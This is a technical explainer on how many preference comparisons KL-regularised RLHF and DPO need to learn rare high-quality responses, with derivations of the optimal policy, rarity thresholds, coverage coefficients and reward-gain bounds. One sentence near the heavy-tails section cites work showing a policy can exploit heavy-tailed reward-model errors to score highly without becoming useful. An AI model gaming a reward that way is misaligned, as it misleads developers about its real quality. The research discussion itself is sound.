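# How many preference samples it takes to learn rare high-quality responses under a KL penalty

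## The problem of learning responses that the data rarely contain

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to a model already trained on a large body of text, and they usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the original. The method works best when good responses are common among those that people compare. Since about 2023, researchers have developed theory about the harder case where good responses are rare, including how many comparisons the training then needs.

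Suppose a model asked to prove a certain theorem writes an excellent proof once in a thousand attempts, and its other attempts have gaps or errors. Annotators read two attempts at a time and mark the better one. After a thousand comparisons, they have read two thousand attempts, which include two excellent proofs on average. But there is a 13.5% chance that they include none, in which case every label only records which of two flawed proofs is better.

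Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that checking a proof is often much easier than producing one, so a model that repeatedly proposes proofs and is told whether they are correct could in principle move past what people can write. But the model is unlikely to produce a new and correct proof by chance. More ordinary tasks have a milder form of the same problem. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, want a coding assistant to know about typical programming mistakes but write like the rare good programmers in its training data.

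### Prompts, policies and rewards

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the text it returns. A policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. Real models build a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as one choice. Song, Swamy and colleagues defend this simplification in *The Importance of Online Data* by arguing that the model's own choices are the only source of randomness between tokens. Under this simplification, the model chooses from a finite but astronomically large set of possible responses.

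The reference policy, π_ref, is the model at the start of preference training. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on well-written example responses.

A reward r(x, y) is a number for the quality of a response. Nobody observes it directly. The standard link between the hidden reward and the visible choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

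P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal reward each get half the votes. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the votes, so comparisons cannot measure absolute quality. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

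### The KL penalty and the policy it favours

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose training raises the probability of the excellent proof from 0.001 to 0.5 and leaves the flawed proofs in their old proportions. The divergence is then 2.76 with the trained policy first and 0.69 with the reference policy first. Preference training puts the trained policy first, which is known as reverse KL. Reverse KL averages over responses from the trained policy, so measuring it requires samples from that policy, as Song and colleagues stress. It is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

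The KL-regularised objective subtracts the penalty from the average reward:

J_β(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over prompts. The number β > 0 is the penalty strength, in the same units as the reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. For a single response, the reward minus the penalty is r − β log(π/π_ref), and the same quantity is −β log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution. It lacks only a divisor that makes it sum to one, and that divisor is Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by it gives

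π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective turns into

J_β(π) = average of β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the unique regularised optimum.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales. The odds between any two responses change by a factor of exp(reward gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, the odds of the better response over the worse one rise by a factor of about 2.7. Two responses of equal reward keep the odds they had, so the optimum preserves the reference policy's variety among equally good answers, whereas a pure reward maximiser could settle on one of them. A rare response gets the same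 multiplier as a common one of equal quality but starts from a lower probability, so unless β is small it may stay rare even when the reward estimate is exact.

### Two ways of fitting a policy to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes through the reward explicitly.

1. Developers draw pairs of responses to each prompt, typically from the reference policy, and annotators mark the better response in each pair.
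2. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) raises the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

The third step needs many new responses but no new human labels, so papers can call RLHF an "online" method even when its comparisons come from a fixed dataset. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the feedback an algorithm uses separately from the responses it samples. They note that feedback is often scarcer because it can require human labour or slow formal verification.

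Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It reads the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

On its own this is little help, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both. It cancels:

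P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π_β(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_β(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Now put the policy under training, π, in the place of π_β and choose it so that the observed choices become as likely as possible. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

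Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with the largest updates on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but Song and colleagues argue that the equivalence early accounts described holds only if the reward implicit in the DPO policy is correct for every prompt and response. Data can at best make that reward correct on average over the responses that the data policy tends to produce, and a rare response hardly affects that average.

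### What counts as success, and how well data cover a target

The sample complexity of a method is the number n of labelled comparisons it needs in order to return, with high probability, a policy that is ε-optimal. For the regularised objective, ε-optimal means that the returned policy π̂ satisfies

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ ε

By the identity above, the left-hand side equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), so coming within ε of the best score is the same as coming within ε/β of the best policy in KL divergence. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a related problem, where the learner samples from a simulator and receives no comparisons, the required number of samples grows as 1/(ε · max{ε, β}), ignoring other factors. When ε is below β, this is 1/(εβ), which grows much more slowly as ε shrinks than the 1/ε² that is usual without a penalty.

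A policy can be ε-optimal without ever producing a rare, high-quality response. Suppose the regularised optimum gives the excellent proof a probability of 0.01. A policy that never writes that proof, but otherwise copies the optimum, falls short of the optimal regularised objective by −β log(0.99), or about 0.01β. It is therefore ε-optimal for any ε above that amount. A guarantee of ε-optimality ensures that the policy gives the proof some probability only if ε is below that amount.

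Some papers measure success differently. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the learned policy's average reward, without the penalty, with that of any policy of interest. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure how close the learned policy comes to the regularised optimum, arguing that a good average reward can hide defects such as a collapse in variety. Two bounds with the same ε may therefore guarantee different things.

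Most bounds also contain a coverage coefficient, which says how well the data represent the policy that the learner is after. If μ is the data policy, the one that produced the compared responses, the coefficient of a target π is

C(π) = largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all prompts and responses

If the excellent proof has probability 0.001 in the data and the target policy writes it half the time, the coefficient is 0.5/0.001 = 500. Foster and colleagues compute this ratio for the regularised optimum, using the reference policy as the data distribution (μ = π_ref). They interpret it informally as the number of draws from the reference policy needed to get a high reward by chance.

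An excellent proof can be worded in many ways, and each exact wording of a long text has a tiny probability. These small probabilities do not make the coefficient large when the target is the regularised optimum and the wordings are equally good, because the optimum multiplies the probability of each wording by the same factor. The coefficient is far larger if the target is one particular wording.

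Other definitions depend less on the worst case. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the target's own responses, which lowers the 500 to about 250. Kim and colleagues compare how much two policies vary along the features that determine the reward; their coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio and can be much smaller. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a coefficient that measures how strongly two candidate reward functions can disagree about one response when they nearly agree on the reference policy's typical output. Whichever ratio a paper uses, it makes a large difference whether the data must cover only the best policy (single-policy coverage) or every policy the learner might return (all-policy coverage).

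Symbols vary from paper to paper, and the penalty strength causes the most trouble. Zhao and colleagues write η for its inverse, so their large η means a weak penalty. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write η for the strength itself, and Kim and colleagues call it γ. The notation from here on is:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | penalty strength, the weight on the KL divergence |
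| η | 1/β; large when the penalty is weak |
| p | total probability that the reference policy gives to the rare good responses to a prompt |
| n | number of labelled comparisons |
| ε | permitted shortfall from the stated optimum |

### Three ways of being outside the data

People often say that a good response lies "outside the training distribution". The phrase covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

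In the mildest case, the response is rare but does appear in the data. The thousand comparisons contain two excellent proofs, each of which probably beat a flawed one. The learner has very little evidence, but more labels on the same kind of data would add to it.

In other cases the model could produce the response, but the finite dataset happens not to contain it. This must be common. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash?* that the usual final layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules allow also has a positive probability. Many correct responses are still so improbable that no realistic sample will contain them. If one draw succeeds with probability p, then k draws contain a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which stays small until k approaches 1/p. Wu and colleagues tested a model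 with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of dice problems with automatically checked answers. It solved none of them within four attempts each, 48% within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. Anyone who had stopped at four attempts would have concluded that the model could not solve them. Even 8,192 failures in a row would not show that p is zero, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700.

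The response is strictly out of reach only in the last situation, where the reference policy assigns it a probability of exactly zero. This can happen when the generation rules forbid certain tokens or cap the length, or when the developers use a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens as the reference policy. If π_ref(y | x) = 0, the closed form gives π_β(y | x) = 0 · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) = 0 for any finite reward and any β above zero. The objective also rules y out, since a policy that assigns y any probability above zero has an infinite KL divergence and a score of minus infinity. More comparisons cannot help, even if they prove that y is the best response anyone has seen. To make y available, the developers would have to change the reference policy or drop the penalty.

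A learned policy can violate this limit. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, of which the reference policy covers only the first two. The optimal policy gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose another policy reduces the optimal probabilities of the first two by 10% each and gives the third the remaining probability of 0.1. The odds between the first two stay the same and no comparison involves the third, so the DPO loss is unchanged and the comparisons cannot reveal the error, even though the true objective falls to minus infinity. Xie and colleagues and Huang and colleagues exclude such policies by convention, setting the DPO loss to its worst possible value for any policy that gives positive probability to responses outside the reference policy's support (the set of responses to which it gives positive probability).

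Informal usage blurs these distinctions. Xie and colleagues say their method can "explore outside the support of the initial model", but their objective contains the KL penalty and their convention rules out leaving that support. The claim makes sense if "outside the support" means very improbable under the initial model, and this is also the best way to read most discussion of novel behaviour in this literature.

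### Rare responses and sparse rewards

Sparse rewards are different from rare responses. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) describe each response by d numerical features and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. They call the reward sparse when only k of the d weights are nonzero, as when a phone buyer cares about price, camera and interface but ignores a hundred other attributes. With n comparisons, a method that exploits this sparsity can reduce the best achievable error from order d/n to order k log(d/k)/n. If 20 of 4,096 features matter, the numerator drops from 4,096 to about 106, ignoring constants. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) builds on this result to argue that fitting a separate reward model can take fewer comparisons than DPO. In reinforcement learning, "sparse reward" can also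 mean that feedback arrives infrequently, which is closer to rarity.

Sparsity, as Yao and colleagues define it, is a property of the reward function, whereas rarity is a property of the reference policy, and either can occur without the other. Their error measure is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so it can be small even when the estimated reward of an unseen response is badly wrong. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature that separates excellent proofs from flawed ones, and every proof in the dataset lacks it. The reward is then very sparse, but the comparisons carry no information about that feature's weight.

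## What the KL penalty allows a rare response to gain

Suppose we know the reward of every response and can compute the regularised optimum exactly. We then need no comparisons, so only the KL penalty can keep a good response rare. More preference labels can only bring a policy closer to this optimum, so if the optimal policy produces excellent proofs 1% of the time, a policy trained on unlimited data will too.

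### The threshold for a one-in-a-thousand response

Split the responses to a prompt into a good set, which has total probability p under the reference policy, and the rest. Give every good response the reward Δ and every other response the reward 0. By the closed form, the good set has weight p · exp(Δ/β) against 1 − p for the rest, so its probability under the optimum is

q = p · exp(Δ/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(Δ/β))

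The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds:

log[q/(1 − q)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + Δ/β

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, obtain this formula for rewards of 0 and 1 as the simplest case of a wider result. The log-odds of success rise by Δ/β on every prompt, whether success was common or rare to begin with. A good set with p = 0.001 starts at log-odds of −6.9, so it needs Δ/β = 6.9 to reach even odds. In general, q is one half when

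β = Δ / log((1 − p)/p) ≈ Δ / log(1/p)

In the excellent proof example, we assume p = 0.001 and Δ = 1, so the excellent proof wins 73% of votes against a flawed one. The threshold is then β = 0.145. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy in nats (natural-log units).

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of an excellent proof | KL divergence (nats) |
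|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.145 | about 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 96% | 6.4 |

The rare response's probability rises abruptly, from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.21 to 0.11. A developer who tried only β = 1 and β = 0.5 might therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

The threshold depends on rarity only through its logarithm. If the excellent proof were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the threshold would only halve, to 0.072. With the same β and Δ on every prompt, whether a good response gets most of the probability therefore depends on how rare it is. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, good responses more common than about one in 22,000 get most of the probability, while a good response at one in a million gets 2.2%.

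### What the shift costs in KL divergence

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable correctness checks, splits the KL divergence into three parts. One part measures the movement of probability between the good set and the rest, and the other two measure changes of proportion within each set. When all good responses have equal reward and so do all the others, the optimum leaves the proportions within each set alone. Only the first part remains:

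KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For small p, raising the rare response's probability to one half takes a KL divergence of about ½ log(1/p) − log 2, which is 2.8 nats in the example. Raising it to one takes log(1/p), or 6.9 nats, so going from one half to one adds more divergence than getting to one half.

The derivative of this KL divergence with respect to q is the new log-odds minus the old. As q, the probability of the good set, increases, expected reward rises at the rate Δ and the penalty rises at the rate β times that difference. The two rates are equal at the optimum, which gives the log-odds formula again. The penalty's rate of increase starts at zero, so even a very strong penalty allows some increase in the probability of a better response.

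### How strong real penalties are

Only the ratio Δ/β matters, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-thousand proof reaches a probability of one half if it has a modest reward advantage of 0.69, which corresponds to winning two votes in three.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum would then give a set of good responses less than half the probability only if the set were rarer than about 1 in 10^434. Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods for tasks with automatic checking omit the penalty. At such settings, the penalty lets the optimum favour any good response that a person could hope to sample. If a trained model still never writes the excellent proof, the cause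 must be the data, the reward estimate or the optimisation.

Some algorithms also rescale the reward, which changes the effective penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. A 0/1 reward with success probability 0.001 has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the division increases the gap between success and failure from 1 to about 32. In the first round of training, a nominal β of 0.5 therefore acts like a β of 0.016. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives how the success probability changes from round to round under exact updates, and proves that it settles above the reference policy's. The calculation uses the true success rate, but in practice the algorithm estimates it from samples. A group of 64 samples contains no excellent proof 94%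 of the time, and the rescaled rewards are then all zero because every reward in the group is equal.

The wider result of Matrenok and colleagues concerns an objective that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k. With 0/1 rewards, the optimum has the same form as before, but with

β / [k · (1 − q)^(k−1)]

in place of β, where q is the optimum's own success probability. When q is close to zero, this is about β/k. With β = 0.5 and k = 8, the optimum writes the excellent proof about 15% of the time, compared with 0.73% under the ordinary objective. On an easy prompt that the reference policy already solves 90% of the time, the ordinary objective raises success to 98.5% and the pass@8 objective leaves it at 90%. Developers can thus help rare successes without weakening the penalty on every prompt.

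### Near misses and equally good alternatives

In practice, flawed proofs vary in quality. Suppose a tenth of them are nearly correct and have a reward of 0.8, while the rest have a reward of 0 and the excellent proof has a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the weight of the excellent proof by about 22,000 and that of the nearly correct proofs by about 3,000. But because the nearly correct proofs start out a hundred times as common, they end up with 93% of the probability. The excellent proof ends up with 6.9%, compared with 96% under the two-level formula.

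The relevant gap is therefore the one between the excellent proof and its best common rivals. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general condition. Two responses y₁ and y₂ are equally likely under the optimum when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]

Treating the excellent proof and the near misses as groups gives a threshold of β = 0.2/log(100), or about 0.043. This is less than a third of the earlier threshold, although the excellent proof is neither rarer nor worse than before. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation with two high-reward responses. The better one had a reward of 1 against 0.75 and was 6.7 times rarer under the reference policy, so by the formula the optimal policy should start to favor it when β falls below 0.132. The switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1.

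Responses with equal reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so weakening the penalty does not make an unfamiliar argument as likely as an equally good familiar one. Better exploration cannot change this, because the objective itself preserves those odds.

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore alter the reward. They choose a quality threshold and find the response z above it that the reference policy is most likely to write. Each response y above the threshold gets the reward of z plus a bonus of β · log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. When β = 0.1, a response one tenth as likely as z gets a bonus of 0.23. The bonus exactly offsets the differences in probability under the reference policy, so the optimal policy gives all responses above the threshold equal probability. In their experiments with language models and models that generate molecules, this change improved quality and variety. The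 change also discards the original differences in reward above the threshold, so the threshold has to be high enough that those differences do not matter.

### When rare success barely changes the policy

A strong penalty limits changes in everything the model does, as well as in how often it succeeds. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, prove a bound on this for long reasoning tasks where the model gets a reward only at the end. They measure change by the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the reference policy earns a positive reward with probability p, then the regularised optimum satisfies

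TV(π_β, π_ref) ≤ (exp(R_max/β) − 1) · p

The proof takes a few lines. Let h(y) = exp(r(y)/β) − 1, which is zero for every unsuccessful response, and let H be its average under the reference policy. Successes have total probability p, so H is at most (exp(R_max/β) − 1) · p. The divisor Z equals 1 + H, and subtracting the two policies gives

π_β(y) − π_ref(y) = π_ref(y) · [h(y) − H] / (1 + H)

The total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute values of these differences. Since |h − H| is at most h + H, the distance is at most H/(1 + H), which is no larger than H.

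In the running example with β = 0.5, the bound is 0.0064 and the true distance is 0.0063. Even with perfect knowledge of the reward, no feature of the output, such as a particular proof length, first step or error, can change in frequency by more than 0.64 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that training with a KL penalty has limited power to change a model's usual behavior when success is rare. This follows only if β is well above the threshold R_max/log(1/p). At the threshold, the bound on total-variation distance is about 1 and the true distance is 0.5. At β = 0.1 the bound is 22, which is no restriction because total-variation distance cannot exceed 1. Most of this slack comes from the last step of the proof. The intermediate expression H/(1 + H) is 0.957 at β = 0.1, and the true distance is 0.956.

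The theorem also requires every unsuccessful response to have a reward of zero. If annotators prefer some flawed proofs to others, the optimal policy can shift a lot of probability among the flawed proofs while the excellent one stays rare.

### The square-root limit on average reward

A broader limit covers rewards that take many values. If the reference policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, the average reward can rise no faster than the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Mroueh (2024) showed this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, to explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose at roughly that rate. A later version of the paper, by Mroueh and Nitsure, keeps this main result.

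Let r̄ be the average reward under the reference policy. The rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if, for every number λ,

log(average under π_ref of exp(λ(r − r̄))) ≤ λ²σ²/2

A normal distribution with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, so the condition roughly means that very high and very low rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Any reward confined to an interval of width b qualifies, with σ² = b²/4. For every policy π with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy, the theorem then gives

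average reward under π − r̄ ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

The proof starts from the variational formula for KL, due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any policy π and any function h whose exponential has a finite average under π_ref,

average of h under π − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ log(average under π_ref of exp(h))

This is the earlier identity for the regularised objective, with β = 1 and h in place of the reward. The left side is the objective, and the right side, log Z, is its maximum.

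Now choose h = λ(r − r̄) for some λ > 0. Write G for the gain in average reward and K for the KL divergence. The formula and the sub-Gaussian condition together give λG − K ≤ λ²σ²/2, and dividing by λ gives

G ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

This holds for every positive λ. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2K/σ²), where it equals √(2σ²K).

The bound holds with equality when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. The optimal policy then shifts the whole reward distribution up by σ²/β, with a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so the same limit applies to RLHF, DPO and sampling N responses and keeping the best.

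### Heavier tails

The ceiling on reward gain depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Suppose a policy moves a small, fixed amount of probability onto responses whose reward is M above average, and their reference probability p is far smaller than that amount. The reward gain per nat of KL divergence is then about M/log(1/p). If rewards are normally distributed, log(1/p) grows like M²/(2σ²), so the gain per nat shrinks as M grows. If the tail is exponential, with p ≈ exp(−M/c), the gain per nat stays near c.

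Rewards of this intermediate kind are called sub-gamma. They satisfy

log(average under π_ref of exp(λ(r − r̄))) ≤ λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c

Here c is a scale parameter, and c = 0 gives back the sub-Gaussian condition for positive λ. The same argument with this new right-hand side yields

G ≤ √(2σ²K) + cK

For large K the linear term dominates, and doubling the divergence can double the gain.

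With still heavier tails, there may be no limit on the average reward a policy can reach. If the probability p of a reward above M falls only as 1/M², then M/log(1/p) grows without limit, and a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. This helps when the reward is correct. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward let a policy get a very high score without becoming more useful.

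### The limits in the running example

The excellent proof has a reward of 1 and the flawed ones have 0, so the reward lies in an interval of width 1 and σ² = 1/4 is a valid choice. But the resulting bound is nearly useless here. At even odds, where K = 2.76, the bound is 1.18, but the gain cannot exceed 0.999.

The smallest valid σ² for a 0/1 reward is (1 − 2p)/(2 log((1 − p)/p)). *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives a new proof of this result. For p = 0.001, this σ² is 0.072, which is 72 times the reward's variance, p(1 − p). Using the variance in the formula would give an incorrect limit of 0.07 on the gain when the optimal policy succeeds half the time, but its gain is 0.5. The variance describes typical samples from the reference policy, whereas the sub-Gaussian condition must also hold for large λ, where the rare successes dominate the average.

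The sub-gamma bound can use the variance. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, recall that a variable with mean zero, variance v and absolute value at most b is sub-gamma with σ² = v and c = b/3. In the example, v = 0.001 and c = 0.333. The table compares both limits with the optimum's actual gain.

| β | Actual gain in average reward | Sub-Gaussian limit (σ² = 0.072) | Sub-gamma limit |
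|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 0.035 | 0.0068 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.25 |

The square-root limit is loosest when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.5 it is more than five times the actual gain, and the ratio approaches 8.5 as β grows. The limit is nearly exact when the excellent proof dominates the output. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that λ = 2 log((1 − p)/p), or 13.8 here, determines the smallest valid σ². Setting 1/β to this value gives β = 0.072, and the optimal policy then writes the excellent proof with probability 0.999, reversing the reference policy's odds. The limit and the gain are then both 0.998. The sub-gamma limit, by contrast, is accurate while success is rare but useless once success is common.

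Mroueh also shows how to tighten the square-root limit with information about the trained policy's rewards. One version swaps the two policies, so that σ² comes from the trained policy and the reference policy comes first in the KL divergence. At even odds, σ² is then 0.25 and the divergence is 0.69. This lowers the limit from 0.63 to 0.59, which is still above the true gain of 0.5.

The square-root limit holds for every policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it at a given KL divergence. Developers can raise the limit only by starting from a reference policy with a different distribution of rewards. If further supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the excellent proof from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the threshold would rise from β = 0.145 to 0.22, and the KL divergence needed to produce the proof half the time would fall from 2.8 nats to 1.6.

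## How many comparisons it takes to observe and rank a rare response

At the penalty strengths common in practice, the regularised optimal policy would produce an excellent proof almost every time. To find that policy, a learning algorithm has to estimate roughly how much higher the reward is for excellent proofs than for others. It can estimate this only from comparisons, so the data must contain excellent proofs, and annotators must label enough comparisons involving them to reveal the gap.

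### Counting appearances

Suppose both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, which writes an excellent proof with probability p = 0.001. The chance that m draws contain no excellent proof is (1 − p)^m, which is at most exp(−pm). This bound falls to δ after log(1/δ)/p draws. For a 95% chance of at least one excellent proof, the data must contain about 3,000 draws, or 1,500 comparisons.

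One appearance gives one label. The Chernoff bound controls how far a larger count can fall below its expected value μ = pm:

P(count ≤ (1 − t)μ) ≤ exp(−t²μ/2) for 0 < t < 1

With t = ½, the right side is 5% when μ is 24. So 24,000 draws, or 12,000 comparisons, contain more than 12 excellent proofs with at least 95% probability. The bound is loose, since the true chance of 12 or fewer is about 0.5%.

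Hoeffding's inequality does the same job for votes. If k votes are independent and each goes to the better response with probability q, then

P(observed share of votes ≤ q − t) ≤ exp(−2kt²)

The excellent proof's expected vote share against a flawed one is 73%, so it fails to win a majority only if its share falls short by at least 23 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of this below 5% once there are 29 votes, and an exact calculation shows that 11 are enough. The inequality works poorly for counting how often excellent proofs appear, because it doesn't account for how small p is. It gives 1.5 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one excellent proof, 500 times the number actually needed.

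A random pair contains exactly one excellent proof with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 1 in 500, and two with probability p², or 1 in a million.

| What the data should contain | Comparisons at p = 0.001 | Comparisons at p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One excellent proof, with 95% probability | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| 11 votes between an excellent and a flawed proof, on average | 5,500 | 5.5 million |
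| More than 12 excellent proofs, by the Chernoff bound | 12,000 | 12 million |
| One pair of two excellent proofs, with 95% probability | 3 million | 3 trillion |

Learning that excellent proofs beat flawed ones takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/p, while ranking excellent proofs directly against each other takes a number proportional to 1/p². A learner can also rank them indirectly, by how often each one beats flawed proofs, but this works badly when the reward gap is large.

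All these counts are for a single prompt, and they treat every excellent proof as the same response. In practice, almost every proof has its own wording and appears only once. Votes on different wordings or different prompts can be pooled only if the reward model learns features that the good responses share.

### Why a low average error says little about rare responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error. Suppose its mean squared error is ε on responses from the reference policy. The excellent proofs contribute p times their own mean squared error to that average, and the other responses contribute at least zero. Hence

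root-mean-square error on excellent proofs ≤ √(ε/p)

and the average alone allows nothing tighter. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.001, the permitted error is 1, which is the entire reward gap in the running example. A reward model that is exact on flawed proofs but gives excellent ones a reward of 0 has precisely this average error. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on excellent proofs, ε would have to be 0.00001.

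Tests on held-out comparisons have the same weakness. If all flawed proofs have equal reward, the true reward function has an average log loss (the quantity that training minimises) of 0.6929 per comparison, and the model that gives excellent proofs the same reward as flawed ones has a log loss of 0.6931. Only about 20 of 10,000 test pairs contain an excellent proof, so a developer would have little chance of noticing the difference. Yet with β = 0.1, a policy optimised against this reward model would write the excellent proof 0.1% of the time instead of 96%.

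The coverage coefficient of Zhao and colleagues generalizes this argument. They divide the squared difference between two candidate reward functions on one response by the mean squared difference under the reference policy, then take the largest ratio over all responses and pairs of functions. If two functions differ by 1 on excellent proofs and agree on everything else, the ratio is 1/p, or 1,000. For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues replace the mean square with a variance and allow a constant shift for each prompt, which does not affect votes. The coefficient is still of order 1/p in this example. It can be much smaller when the reward depends on a few shared features, because the two functions then cannot differ on excellent proofs alone.

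### What maximum likelihood guarantees

The standard estimate of the reward is the candidate function under which the observed labels are most probable. Suppose there are N candidates, one of which, r*, is the true reward. For a candidate r and the i-th compared pair, let dᵢ be the error in the reward difference:

dᵢ = [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)]

Let κ be the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate then satisfies

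sum of dᵢ² over the n comparisons ≤ (8/κ) · log(N/δ)

The proof bounds the probability that a wrong candidate r fits the labels at least as well as the truth r*. When r* generates the labels, the square root of the ratio between a label's probability under r and its probability under r* is on average at most exp(−κdᵢ²/8). Multiplying over all n comparisons and applying Markov's inequality shows that r fits at least as well as r* with probability at most exp(−κ · (sum of dᵢ²)/8). For any candidate that violates the bound, this probability is at most δ/N. Adding the probabilities for all N candidates gives at most δ, and this step introduces the factor log N.

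If rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is 0.197 and 8/κ is about 41. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) use bounds of this type for rewards in this range, with the slightly smaller slope 1/(2e).

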